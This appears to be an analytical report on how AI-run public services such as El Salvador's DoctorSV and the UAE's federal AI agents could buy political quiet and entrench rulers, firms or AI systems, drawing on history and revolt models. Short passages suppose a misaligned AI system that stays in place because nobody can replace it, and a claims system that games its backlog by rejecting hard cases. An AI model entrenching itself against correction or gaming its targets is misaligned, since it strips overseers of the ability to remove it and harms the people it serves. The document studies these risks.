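# AI-run public services as a means of buying political quiet and keeping power

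## What it means to buy political quiet with services

Governments have long handed out food, money and entertainment, partly in the hope that recipients will stay quiet. They could use services run by artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. One AI system might handle a family's benefit claims, answer its medical questions, tutor its children and fill in its tax return, and whoever controls that system controls something the family would hate to lose. Such services might keep people from protesting, voting a government out or switching an AI system off, but researchers have hardly measured their political effects. Most of the evidence comes from autocracies, welfare programmes and party machines, where people delivered the benefits, so it may not fully apply to AI.

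Three cases need separating, because different things are at stake in each.

A ruling party that wants to stay in power might launch an app through which every household gets child benefit, clinic appointments and free legal advice. The party may simply hope for gratitude. It may also let people know, without putting it in writing, that the app works better for its supporters.

A company may want to protect a product or its operating licence. If a million shopkeepers run their accounts through the company's assistant, a regulator who wants to suspend the assistant will have to face their objections.

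An AI system that pursues aims its users would not accept may stay in place simply because it is useful, even if nobody intends this. Hospital staff may notice that their scheduling software behaves oddly but leave it running because none of them remembers how to draw up a rota by hand.

The government case reflects a wider worry about power. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, argues in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration* that governments now have selfish reasons to look after people who work, pay taxes and might rebel, and that automation could weaken those reasons. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) imagine a state that looks efficient and even benevolent while its citizens lose their influence over it.

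### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | Giving people benefits so that they support a ruler or at least do not oppose them | A mayor offers a loud critic a paid seat on an advisory board |
| Quiescence | The absence of protest or organised opposition, whether people are content, afraid or resigned | A lift stays broken for a year and no tenant complains |
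| Entrenchment | A change that makes a ruler, firm or system harder to remove or correct later | A club chairman rewrites the rules so that only a unanimous vote can unseat him |
| Repression | Raising the cost of opposition through surveillance, arrest, censorship or violence | Police photograph everyone on a march and then visit them at home |
| Universal benefit | A good or service open to everyone, whatever their politics | A public library lends to anyone who lives in the town |
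| Targeted benefit | A good or service that the provider can give to some people and withhold from others | A councillor picks which streets get new paving |
| Clientelism | Exchanging targeted benefits for political support, with some check on whether the support was given | A party worker hands out food parcels and asks to see a photo of the ballot |
| Rentier state | A state that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, not on taxing its citizens' work | A country pays its teachers out of oil sales and has no income tax |
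| Attribution | Whom people credit or blame for a benefit | Parents thank the head teacher for lunches that the national government pays for |
| Dependence | How much worse off a person or institution would be if a service stopped, given the alternatives | A village with one bus route has more to lose from a strike than a city with a metro |
| Fallback capacity | The staff, records and rival providers that could take over if a service were switched off | A pharmacy keeps paper records and can dispense when the computers fail |
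| Misaligned system | An AI system that pursues aims other than those its users or the public would accept | A claims system clears its backlog by rejecting every difficult case |
| Correction | Finding a fault in a system or government and then changing, replacing or stopping it | A town discovers errors in its parking software, refunds the fines and changes supplier |
| Difference-in-differences | A method that compares the change over time in places that got a policy with the change in places that did not | Protests fall by ten in towns with new free buses and by four in towns without, so the method credits the buses with six |

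The bus example is valid only if both groups of towns would have changed in the same way without the buses, and critics of such studies usually attack that assumption.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known phrase for this idea, "bread and circuses", is misleading. It comes from *Satire X*, in which the Roman poet Juvenal, writing in the early second century AD, mocked a crowd celebrating the fall of Sejanus, the emperor Tiberius's powerful deputy. The same crowd would have hailed Sejanus as emperor if his plot had succeeded. Juvenal wrote that this mob once granted high office and legions, and now wants only bread and circuses. Later readers took the line to mean that emperors bought the Romans' freedom with food and chariot races. But the historian Devereaux (2024) points out in *On Bread and Circuses* that in the poem the people lose their votes first, and only afterwards come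 to want nothing but bread and games.

The grain dole does not look much like a bribe either. By Devereaux's account, a recipient, probably one per household, got five modii (about 44 litres) of unmilled grain a month, or sixty modii a year, when a family needed roughly 100 to 200. Julius Caesar, who did more than anyone to destroy the republic, cut the number of recipients from over 300,000 to 150,000, and Augustus settled on 200,000. The dole cost the treasury perhaps 60 million sesterces a year, while the army cost well over 400 million.

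The dole did steady the price of grain. Speculators had less reason to hoard when everyone knew that the emperor held about a fifth of the city's supply, and this averted most bread riots. Devereaux argues that the Romans gave up their votes because they were exhausted by six decades of civil war, which Augustus ended. The Roman case is therefore decent evidence that a service can remove one particular cause of riots, but almost no evidence that people trade away their political rights for a service.

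The claim about a trade really belongs to Étienne de La Boétie, a French jurist who wrote around 1552. In *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* he tells how the Persian king Cyrus, facing a revolt in the Lydian city of Sardis, opened brothels, taverns and public games there and never again had to draw the sword against the Lydians. Tyrants, he goes on, gave out wheat, wine and a coin, and the crowd cheered, although they were "merely recovering a portion of their own property". (This jibe assumes a ruler who lives off his subjects, which an oil state or a heavily automated one might not.)

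Yet La Boétie thought the "mainspring" of tyranny was a chain of people who profit from it, rather than gifts to the crowd. In his account, five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, six thousand more hold provinces and finances under the six hundred, and by the end of the chain millions have some stake. His anecdotes are not evidence in any modern sense, but his distinction between small gifts to everyone and large gifts to the people who do the ruler's work has lasted. The two policies may well have different effects.

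In *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*, a chapter of *Democracy in America* published in 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a despotism without a tyrant. An "immense and tutelary power" provides for people's security, eases their pleasures, manages their main concerns and keeps them in "perpetual childhood". It bribes nobody and hardly ever uses force, and people may even elect it. Tocqueville thought an elected guardian far better than an unaccountable one, but he doubted that voting would protect people much, because those who have stopped running their own small affairs lose the habit of judging and then choose their rulers badly. He expected the arrangement to end soon, with the nation either creating freer institutions or submitting to a single master.

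All three writers argued from anecdote and imagination. The American political scientist Frances Fox Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward made the idea testable. Their *Regulating the Poor* (1971) holds that governments expand poor relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder and cut it back when order returns. "A placid poor get nothing," they wrote, "but a turbulent poor sometimes get something." *Ritualized Degradation in the Twenty-First Century* (Brisman, 2012), which reviews the book chapter by chapter, shows that its argument rests heavily on timing. In the Great Depression, millions of Americans were out of work long before the federal government sent aid, and Piven and Cloward attribute the change to rising unrest. In the 1950s, large numbers of the rural poor moved to the cities and got neither jobs nor welfare. The welfare rolls shot up only in the 1960s, above all after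 1964, when disorder was spreading and the Democratic Party needed black voters in the North. Cash was also easier and cheaper to grant than changes in housing, health care, schools or employment.

In the other half of the cycle, officials cut relief once unrest subsides to push people into low-wage jobs. They treat those who still receive it, such as the old and the disabled, badly enough to frighten everyone else into working.

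The thesis combines two claims. The first is that unrest leads to more relief. Davey (1995), in *The fate of the placid poor*, says studies repeatedly confirmed this, though Robert Albritton had used data to dispute it in 1979. The second is that relief reduces unrest, and anyone who hopes to buy quiet needs this claim to be true, since riots could win welfare that calms nobody. The thesis also applies only partly to an automated economy. Its account of why relief expands depends on a public that can still cause trouble, and its account of why relief shrinks depends on employers who want cheap labour.

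### What quiet can mean

Even where relief brings quiet, researchers still have to work out what the quiet consists of. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), Gaventa studied why people living with glaring inequality did not rebel in the Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area in central Appalachia where outside companies owned the land and the minerals. His answer, restated briefly in *Beyond the Prepositions* (Gaventa 2020), follows the political theorist Steven Lukes in giving power three dimensions. Elites won the open decisions about resources. They also kept awkward issues off the agenda, so many fights never started. Over time, they instilled a sense of powerlessness, until people accepted the state of things. *Lukes on power* (2010) describes this last dimension as covering cases in which people willingly act against their most basic interests without being coerced.

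Neighbours can also discourage people from speaking out. Discard Studies' *New Article Alert! Power, Quiescence, and Pollution* (2014) quotes a person who had raised the issue of contamination around a zinc smelter. A family friend then refused to speak to them for over a year, believing that such talk would harm the town.

If protests fall by half after a government opens a free AI clinic, people may be content, afraid or resigned, and a count of protests doesn't show which. If they are content, they should also back the government in a secret ballot, and the calm should last about as long as the clinic stays good. If they fear that the clinic will turn away known protesters, the calm should end once they learn that it can't. If they have given up, the clinic may have had nothing to do with the fall in protests. Opinion polls help less than one would hope, because a sense of powerlessness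 itself leads people to justify the system they live under, according to research reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015).

The quiet may also not be real. The anthropologist James Scott objected in 1990 that Gaventa had overlooked resistance which people hid from elites and visiting researchers. Gaventa later called this one of the most useful criticisms of the book. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) noted that the valley's four counties gave Donald Trump about 80 per cent of their votes in 2016. Over the previous forty years, the same area had also produced two large community groups that someone looking only at presidential elections would have missed. Both began in places that mining companies tightly controlled, and they fought those companies over destructive mining and unequal taxes.

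### The chain of claims

For AI-run services to buy quiet and keep someone in power, some or all of the following would have to be true.

1. AI systems can deliver services that people value while relying on far fewer human staff.
2. Those in charge find benefits a better bargain than force or neglect.
3. They can pay for the benefits, perhaps without taxing their citizens' work.
4. The benefits reduce protest and rebellion.
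5. People credit the provider, and not somebody else, for what they receive.
6. The provider can threaten to withdraw the service, and people believe the threat.
7. Users defend the provider when a regulator or a rival moves against it.
8. Institutions come to depend on a system so heavily that they keep it running after they have found a fault in it.

No single case needs every link in the chain. A government that people fear can do without their gratitude. A misaligned system could do without both fear and gratitude, as long as it was useful and nobody had kept the means to replace it. Some of the links also conflict. A universal benefit may calm more people than a targeted one, but once a ruler has promised it to everyone, it is harder to take away from one dissenter.

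### Telling pacification from good government

None of this yet distinguishes a bribe from a decent public clinic. Motive doesn't distinguish them, because elected politicians build clinics to win votes, and nobody should want them to stop. Whether the recipients benefit doesn't either, because they usually do. Piven and Cloward themselves regarded the growth of the welfare rolls as true reform, since it gave money to people who might otherwise have had neither jobs nor income.

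Two questions work better. The first is whether people who oppose the provider still get the benefit. A state pension passes this test if it arrives on the same day for government supporters and for people who marched against the government, while a food parcel that stops after the march fails. The second is whether people can still remove the provider. For that they need a scheduled election, a rival who could win it, and someone who can run the service as soon as the provider is gone.

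A government can pass one test and fail the other. A regime that runs an honest health service for everyone but holds no elections passes the first and fails the second. A city machine that paves only the streets of its supporters, but could be voted out next year, does the opposite. A clean record on the first test proves little if nobody has dared to oppose the provider, because its treatment of opponents is then untested. Tocqueville's guardians are harder to classify because their subjects keep the vote but lose the practice of using it. The second test should therefore consider whether people have recently removed anyone from office, as well as whether the law lets them.

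The same questions apply to a company. Can a customer who campaigns against the firm keep their account, and can a regulator suspend the firm's licence without cutting off every other customer? For a misaligned AI system, almost the only question that matters is whether it can be removed. Such a system might serve its critics as well as its admirers and still be impossible to stop, if the agency that runs it could not switch it off and still pay people's benefits the next day.

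## What changes when software replaces the people who deliver services

El Salvador and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are trying to run public services on AI at national scale. El Salvador offers free medical consultations through DoctorSV, a phone app that uses Google's AI model Gemini. The UAE wants AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks rather than just answer questions, to handle half of its federal government's work by spring 2028. Neither country has yet shown that it can do without its staff, and DoctorSV has gone from 1,200 doctors to more than 3,300.

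### DoctorSV in El Salvador

President Nayib Bukele presented the DoctorSV app in a national address in November 2025 (Galdamez, *Salvadoran Government Unveils DoctorSV, a Free AI-Powered Mobile Platform*, 2025). The government opened it one age group at a time. By 21 November, about a week after the launch, everyone between 18 and 60 could use it (El Salvador in English, *AI-Powered DoctorSv's Gradual Expansion Continues*, 2025).

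Knobloch, in *DoctorSV*, describes how a patient downloads the app, creates a record and enters symptoms in a form, and how the software then analyses the answers and books a video call with a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. In *More care for all*, Gupta and Eddé (2026), two Google Cloud executives, write that Gemini takes notes during the call, proposes diagnoses that fit the patient's history, suggests treatments and warns of serious risks. The doctor can also view X-rays and scans on screen. The patient then gets an electronic prescription and collects the medicine free from a pharmacy in the scheme.

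In April 2026 Bukele launched a second phase for people with diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. According to Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026), patients fill in a questionnaire, and the software looks for risk factors and orders laboratory tests without a doctor's appointment. It sorts the results for a doctor and later sends patients messages about keeping up their treatment. Many people could benefit. Edgardo von Euw, a physician who presented the scheme with Bukele, said about three million Salvadorans have a chronic disease. Only six in ten Salvadorans with high blood pressure know they have it, and only one in ten with kidney disease do.

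The government often cites 30,000 consultations a day. In February 2026 an official gave that number as a goal, according to the Cuban news agency Prensa Latina (2026). In April a Google director described it as the system's capacity and put actual traffic at 18,000 calls a day, while Bukele, at the same event, spoke of "the 30,000 daily appointments" as though they were already happening (MercoPress, *Bukele bets on Google to build "world's best health system"*, 2026). By November the operators had counted 5.4 million consultations in the first year, or about 15,000 a day, according to Díaz Díaz (2026) in *DoctorSV acumuló 5,4 millones de consulta en El Salvador*. Leaving out the 1.5 million from before mid-April raises the average to roughly 18,500, so traffic seems to have grown little since the spring, though it is still high for a country of about six million people.

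The user numbers are harder to believe. Google claimed 2.3 million in July, but in November the operators claimed only two million. Dinero's *With 57 votes, Assembly approves US$75 million loan* cites official data for 4.5 million. The February plan was supposed to benefit the same number of people, so someone may have reported the target as a result.

The government cut the ordinary health service while it was launching the app. It dismissed 7,700 health workers in 2025, including general practitioners and nurses. *Bukele's Close Friend Wins Contract in A.I. Health Experiment*, an investigation by Alvarado and Reyes for the news outlet El Faro, describes DoctorSV as one of the government's main ways of replacing thousands of primary-care workers it laid off under a fiscal adjustment prescribed by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

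El Salvador and Google announced a seven-year agreement in 2023, and the ruling party then passed a rule requiring the state to spend at least $500 million on it. The details of the agreement remain secret. Loans from CAF, a Latin American development bank, pay for much of the app.

More is known about the contract to store, transport and dispense DoctorSV's medicines, which the government awarded on 18 May 2026 to a pharmacy chain run by Erick Vega. Bukele is godfather to one of Vega's sons, and members of Vega's family hold senior posts in the ruling party and the president's office. Bidders had three and a half hours to submit offers, and 14 did. Vega did not answer El Faro's questions. Alvarado and Reyes document a friendship and a hurried tender, but they do not prove a bribe. La Boétie's distinction between small gifts to everyone and large ones to a ruler's helpers is still useful,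 because even a universal benefit needs suppliers, and a government can give those contracts to its friends.

### The Emirates and Dubai

The UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced in April 2026 that AI agents would take on half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. The cabinet did not approve a full strategy until late November. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets: train 80,000 federal employees, halve the time government operations take, and improve the "quality and accuracy" of the government's output by 90 per cent, though it is unclear what the last target means in practice.

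The agents will run on FedAI, a platform shared by ministries. A ministry that wants an agent to renew trade licences, for example, can build it with tools from FedAI's partners and run it on government-controlled machines, without buying its own computers and models. The government announced 17 partners on 27 November. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the Emirati company Arabic.AI among them. The government had not published the full list as of 29 November, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026). Residents will first encounter the system through Mira, an assistant for federal services due in March 2027.

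Dubai, one of the seven emirates, has its own programme. On 18 November its crown prince approved the City AI Agent, which is meant to handle a resident's request across every city department involved. Someone moving to Dubai might ask once and get a tenancy registration, an electricity account and a school application. That is still a plan, but he also launched 93 agents for back-office work in human resources, finance and procurement. Dubai expects them to carry out 34 million tasks a year and save 812,000 working hours and 151 million dirhams (about $41 million), as Saseendran (2026) reported in *Dubai launches "City AI Agent" to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*.

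Those savings are smaller than they sound, at 86 seconds and a little over a dollar per task. The hours saved equal about 450 full-time jobs across 85 government bodies, and an ordinary software upgrade might save as much.

### India and Mexico

A government can build such a service without authoritarian motives. India's public telemedicine platform, eSanjeevani, has relied largely on human doctors on video calls. It has handled more than 150 million consultations since 2020, according to *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS)*. The paper describes doctors who have too many patients, cannot examine them properly and have no software to help them make decisions, and it proposes AI support for rural Rajasthan. In Mexico, President Claudia Sheinbaum announced in November 2026 that her government was developing an AI app for medical guidance,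 according to Tribuna's *Gobierno de México alista nueva aplicación de salud con IA* (2026).

India has had roughly one consultation for every ten people over several years, while El Salvador had close to one per person in a single year. The two countries also differ in who controls the doctors. India's states run most of its public health care, and opposition parties govern several of them, so a prime minister who wanted to use eSanjeevani against opponents would need help from rivals. Bukele would not need such help, because the national government owns the hospital that operates DoctorSV and his party controls the legislature.

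### The case for these services

With DoctorSV, El Salvador's telemedicine app, a mother whose child has a fever at two in the morning can see a doctor without paying bus fare, losing a day's wages or spending the night in a waiting room. LatinNews' *El Salvador rolls out new phase of AI-assisted telemedicine project* (2026) reported that CAF promised shorter waits and no travel when it backed the app. Patients who stay at home also shorten the queue for those who have to come in. Iván Solano, president of El Salvador's Medical College, objects to the app's preferential share of money and supplies, but has said it may be an immediate solution for some people. The IMF has also acknowledged positive results.

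AI can also save skilled staff time. Gupta and Eddé report that radiology departments in Saudi Arabia cut the time they spend writing reports by 87 per cent. The figure comes from a company selling the product, but doctors commonly complain about paperwork, and even half that saving would be useful.

Replacing clerks with software should also reduce petty corruption. A clerk can sell places in a queue, or lose a file and charge for finding it. Software that applies one rule to everybody can't take bribes, and it records who waited and for how long. People without connections in the ministry should gain most. The argument is good, but neither El Salvador nor the UAE has published figures on bribes before and after the change. Some of the corruption may also move to procurement, where the sums are larger and fewer people are watching.

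Other patients need care that no app can provide. Peña and Gressier's *Chronic Illnesses That A.I. Can't Treat* describes a Salvadoran who travels 224 kilometres a week for dialysis, which can't be done by video call. Rafael Aguirre of a Salvadoran doctors' union says chronic patients also need regular in-person examinations, because a doctor on a screen may miss complications or find them late.

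### Cost, reach and the record

DoctorSV costs about $10 million a month, according to IMF estimates reported in *FMI plantea que salvadoreños paguen por usar DoctorSV* (Puente, 2026). That is about $22 a consultation, perhaps including medicines and tests. Its 3,300 doctors handle 18,500 consultations a day, an average of only five or six each. Many may work part-time, but these figures don't suggest that Gemini has sharply reduced the medical labour in a consultation.

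Bukele has said that AI agents will treat patients "separately and in parallel" to the human doctors. If they can do so safely, each extra consultation would cost little more than the computing, and the government could expand the service quickly without hiring anyone.

Under the older model, serving more people required more staff. *In-kind incentives and health worker performance* describes how El Salvador built its primary care around local teams from 2010. A rural team had a doctor, two nurses, three community health workers and a general helper for about 3,000 people, so reaching another 3,000 meant hiring seven more workers.

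The teams took a census of their area and drew up a risk profile for each family, so keeping records on people's health is not new. DoctorSV puts the records in one place, where staff at every point of care can use them. This is good for patients, because a doctor in San Salvador can see an allergy recorded in a distant village. Bukele compared the follow-up software to "a person" assigned to each Salvadoran, which would take more staff than any health service could afford.

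But whoever runs the system can find out who needs insulin, who asked for help with depression and when each of them last called. A government that wanted to treat some patients worse could sort the entire country in minutes and adjust the service person by person, without relying on a local nurse's memory. The main complaints about DoctorSV concern its budget, quality, secrecy and data protection, and don't include claims that it turns opponents away. Salvadorans have reasons to worry about their data, though. In 2021, business people, journalists and activists reported that somebody had used their personal details without permission in Chivo Wallet, the government's Bitcoin app.

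### The people who could say no

Suppose a health minister wants to stop free insulin for everyone who joined a march. In a system of local clinics, hundreds of doctors and nurses have to carry out the order. A few refuse. More probably pretend to comply and write the prescription in the name of the patient's sister. Somebody photographs the memo and sends it to a newspaper, and if enough staff are angry, they strike. The minister can foresee all this, so may never give the order.

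In a fully automated service, the same minister needs a list of names from the march, matched with patient records, and a rule that marks certain prescriptions as "under review". Perhaps five technicians know about it. The patients notice only a delay, and each may think it is bad luck. Automation shortens La Boétie's chain of helpers, so the minister has to pay, persuade or frighten fewer people.

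Teachers and clerks matter here as well as doctors. El Salvador has agreed with Elon Musk's xAI to bring its chatbot Grok to 5,000 schools and over a million children. A teacher who dislikes a page in the official history book can skip it or let her students see that she dislikes it, but an AI tutor configured by the ministry will teach the page as written. Dubai's 93 AI agents work in finance, procurement and human resources, where a clerk might otherwise notice a strange invoice and mention it to someone.

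Public staff are only a limited check on those in power. Most obey most orders, including bad ones, and party machines have often relied on clerks and party workers to hand out favours and check up on voters. Replacing those people removes some abuse along with some resistance. Strikes are usually about pay, and patients suffer when clinics close. But automation also removes protection in the rare case when an order is bad enough for many people to refuse it at once. The value of that protection is impossible to measure, because it works mostly by deterring leaders from giving such orders in the first place.

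Software can also make abuse easier to prove. A rule that penalises protesters is written in the system in plain text, and a copy of it would convince a court more readily than rumours from clinics. This helps only if someone outside the government can inspect the system, and in El Salvador even the contract is secret.

The supplier might also refuse. Google could decline to help with a purge of patient records, and it would be hard to replace overnight. But the decision would then rest with one company that has a long contract to protect, instead of thousands of workers who could each refuse on grounds of conscience. The UAE's plans weaken even this check, because at least 90 per cent of its agents are to run inside secure government infrastructure, where a supplier may not see what they do. An AI model could also refuse if its developers had trained it to, but whoever runs the system could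 then install a more obedient one.

In El Salvador, staff are losing the power to refuse through ordinary pressure from their employer, which doesn't require AI. In October 2026 a health campaign group said that DoctorSV's doctors had complained of verbal abuse, shorter breaks, a ban on mobile phones and threats to their contracts. The phone ban could be meant to protect patients' privacy, but it also makes leaking harder. These doctors work for a government that has just dismissed 7,700 of their colleagues, and most of them probably see the dismissals as a warning.

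The doctors' complaints still got out, and a strike would still disrupt care. It might disrupt more than before, because the patients of 3,300 doctors all use a single platform, and a walkout would stop consultations across the country within the hour. If Bukele's parallel AI agents come to work well, the same walkout would only slow the service down. Replacing most of the doctors with AI would therefore matter far more politically than launching an app in which AI supports them.

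### What anyone has measured

| Programme | Target, forecast or promise | Result reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| DoctorSV, volume | 30,000 consultations a day | 5.4 million in the first year, about 15,000 a day |
| DoctorSV, quality | "The best health system in the world" | 97% of patients satisfied, by the operators' own count |
| UAE federal agents | Half of sectors, services and processes within two years | None yet; the cabinet approved the strategy in November 2026 |
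| Dubai's 93 agents | 812,000 hours and 151 million dirhams saved a year | None yet; the agents started in November 2026 |

The best test so far is a planned randomised trial, Hospital El Salvador's *Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of AI-Assisted Telemedicine to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy*, which is meant to include 180 of the app's doctors. Some of them will lose the AI assistant for the length of the study. Three experts, who will not know which doctors had it, will then read the consultation notes and judge whether each diagnosis was right. The design is respectable, but the experts will see only what the doctor wrote down, so they can't catch a symptom that nobody asked about. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues chose a more telling outcome for their trial in 16 Kenyan clinics: whether a patient's treatment failed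 within 14 days.

The Salvadoran trial also compares video calls with AI to video calls without it, so it won't show how the app compares with a clinic, which matters to Salvadorans who have lost their local doctor. The budget suggests the government has little interest in finding out. Of the $46.1 million it requested in July 2026 for the second phase, $687,500 was for evaluation and other costs, according to *Gobierno pide $46.1 millones para financiar la segunda Fase* (Alegria, 2026). DoctorSV's own director is a co-author of *Nationwide implementation of AI-assisted telemedicine in El Salvador* (Aslibekyan, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed letter about the programme.

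Neither the trial nor the UAE's published targets include a political outcome, and nobody involved has said they will check whether users protest less, vote differently or think better of the government. In El Salvador, the government opened the first four stages of the launch in about a week. That was too fast to detect a change in opinion through a difference-in-differences comparison of people just young enough to get the app and those just too old. Bukele had also won re-election in 2024 with more than 80 per cent of the vote, largely because of his crackdown on gangs. An app could hardly make him much more popular, and a pollster would struggle to tell whether patients supported him because of the app or because they felt safer.

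## How rulers choose between benefits, force and neglect

Nayib Bukele has given Salvadorans free access to a doctor on their phones and has carried out a mass crackdown on gangs. Most rulers mix benefits with force, and they can also neglect people who pose no threat to them. AI could make both benefits and force cheaper, so it isn't obvious which one rulers will use more. A simple model of revolt helps answer this question.

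### The price of quiet

Imagine a citizen who is deciding whether to join a revolt. The revolt has a chance p of succeeding. Success would be worth R to her, perhaps because a new government would share out the country's wealth. Taking part costs her k, which covers lost wages and the risk of a beating or prison. On average, then, revolt is worth pR − k to her, and she stays quiet if the ruler gives her a benefit b that is worth at least as much:

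b ≥ pR − k

If p is 0.2, R is $1,000 and k is $100, revolt is worth $100 to a person (0.2 × $1,000 − $100), so the ruler has to give her $100 to keep her quiet. Doing this for ten million people like her costs $1 billion.

Suppose a ruler has 10 million citizens, each of whom expects to gain $200 from a revolt and lose $100 by joining it. To prevent a revolt, the ruler must give each citizen a benefit they value at $100. If AI cuts the cost of delivering services by 90 per cent, the ruler can supply that benefit for $10 per person, or $100 million in total. If surveillance instead halves the chance of a successful revolt, because the police find the organisers first, the expected gain falls to $100. This only matches the expected loss, so the required benefit is zero. The ruler's choice therefore depends on whether services or surveillance becomes cheaper faster.

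| Change | Benefit needed per person | Cost of quiet for 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $1 billion |
| AI cuts delivery costs by 90% | $100, delivered for $10 | $100 million |
| Surveillance cuts p by a quarter | $50 | $500 million |
| Surveillance halves p | $0 | Only the cost of the surveillance |
| A recession halves k | $150 | $1.5 billion |
| A richer economy doubles R | $300 | $3 billion |

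The last two rows matter because AI might bring about both changes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) that revolt threatens elites most when people have little to lose by it, as in a recession. Workers who had lost their jobs to software would be in the same position. If AI also made the country much richer, people would have more to gain by revolting. The 90 per cent saving applies only to services that software can deliver, so cash payments would still cost the ruler their full amount.

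The formula also assumes that anyone who joins a revolt loses the benefit. If the benefit is universal and failed rebels keep it, they give it up only if they win, so it deters them much less. The ruler then needs b of at least R − k/p, which is $500 in the example, five times the amount needed when all rebels lose the benefit. This gives him a strong financial reason to prefer a service he can cut off.

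Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, built a fuller model of this kind. Every revolt in it succeeds, but the fighting destroys part of the economy, and how much it destroys varies from one period to the next. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the winners can deny a share to anyone who stayed at home. Without that assumption, everybody would have a reason to let others take the risk, because one person in ten million hardly affects whether a revolt succeeds. Real rebels often can't exclude those who stayed at home, so people may stay quiet for much less than the formula suggests, or for nothing.

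### Why a promise may not be enough

Citizens want the benefit to continue, but once the danger of revolt has passed, the ruler has no reason to provide it. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because the person making it will later gain by breaking it.

Suppose citizens could revolt this year and will settle only for benefits worth at least $1,000 each over ten years, starting now. The ruler can afford at most $200 each a year and will pay only in years when a revolt is possible. If a revolt is possible every year, citizens can expect up to $2,000, so they accept. If the chance that a revolt is possible is only one in ten in each later year, they can expect at most $200 now and $180 over the other nine years. That comes to $380, so they revolt. Benefits can prevent the revolt only if that yearly chance is at least about 44 per cent.

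Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why elites gave up power. When poor people don't believe a rich minority's promises, the minority can extend the vote, which lets poor voters set taxes themselves. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1831, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The argument also implies that well-organised workers may be less likely to win real political power, because the constant threat they pose makes the elite's offer of welfare believable. Germany in the late nineteenth century had Europe's largest left-wing party and got Bismarck's welfare state, but it became a full democracy only in 1919. Britain and France had weaker workers' parties and widened the vote earlier.

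A few national histories can't prove the theory. Values and party rivalry also played some part, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably explain why British women got the vote. But party rivalry alone doesn't explain the British reform of 1867 well, because the Conservatives who passed it gave most of the new votes to towns where they were weak, and they lost the next election.

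In the lecture slides *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, Acemoglu (2026) attributes the rise and fall of the threat from citizens to changes in their ability to act together. Surveillance undermines that ability. A ruler who relied on surveillance might go years without having to buy quiet with benefits, then face a crisis in which nobody believed his offers.

Some benefits are more credible as promises of future support because they are hard to take back. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, both under the threat of communism. A farmer with a title deed can keep farming after the government stops supporting him, whereas a patient who relies on a medical app needs the government to keep paying for it. AI services may therefore be cheap to provide but less convincing as promises, unless something else makes them hard to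 withdraw.

Benefits can also backfire by showing that rulers are afraid. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) take up Machiavelli's advice that a prince should either crush people or pamper them. They consider a case in which citizens don't know how strong the ruling elite is. A strong elite would repress, a middling one would offer a modest concession, and a weak one would have to concede full democracy. But a weak elite is tempted to offer only the modest concession, to pass for a stronger one.

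Suppose a successful revolt would bring each citizen $500, a failed one would cost each $100, and the elite's concession is worth $200 to each. Citizens can then expect to gain more by revolting if they think the elite is more likely weak than strong. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of Louis XVI, who, on Tocqueville's reading, showed his subjects how weak he was by summoning France's representative assembly in 1789.

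A government can launch an AI service quickly, as El Salvador did with DoctorSV, so a frightened ruler might launch one during a wave of protest. A launch would look most like panic then, and would reveal much less of the ruler's fear in a calm year.

### Whose support a ruler needs

A ruler can survive losing the support of most farmers, but losing a few generals may end his rule. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with several co-authors, starts from this difference. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy, but only a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship.

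Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on supporters. If he needs 1,000 of them, he can give each $100,000, which buys a good deal of loyalty. If he needs five million, they get $20 each, and he would do better to spend the money on clean water, which they can all use. The larger the coalition a ruler needs, the more he therefore favours public goods over private rewards.

Small coalitions tend to be loyal. A rival may promise a ruler's 1,000 supporters more money, but once in power he can choose his own favourites. If he picks 1,000 people from a selectorate of 100,000 eligible people, each supporter has only a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place. Most will stay with the current ruler, even if he pays them less than he could.

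Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add the possibility of revolt. Public goods make people more content, but some, such as a free press and the right to assemble, also help people organise. A threatened ruler can therefore expand public goods to reduce anger, or cut them to make revolt harder. In one of their simulations, rulers faced a serious threat only if their coalitions had between 39 and 662 members. Rulers with smaller coalitions provided too few public goods for people to organise, and those with larger coalitions provided enough that people had little reason to revolt. Threatened rulers cut public goods if their coalitions had fewer than 494 members and expanded them if they had more. In data on actual governments, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that threatened rulers with oil or aid money tended to cut public goods,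 while those without it tended to expand them and to democratise.

AI could make it easier for rulers to please people without helping them organise. A ruler who wanted a healthy and educated workforce used to need thousands of teachers and doctors, who talked to each other and to the public. An AI tutor can teach algebra without bringing together teachers who might unionise, and its operator can make it refuse questions about rallies. A ruler with a small coalition might therefore be more willing to pay for universal services than selectorate theory implies. But if software replaces clerks and police officers whose cooperation he used to need, his winning coalition shrinks, and he has more reason to spend on private rewards for its remaining members.

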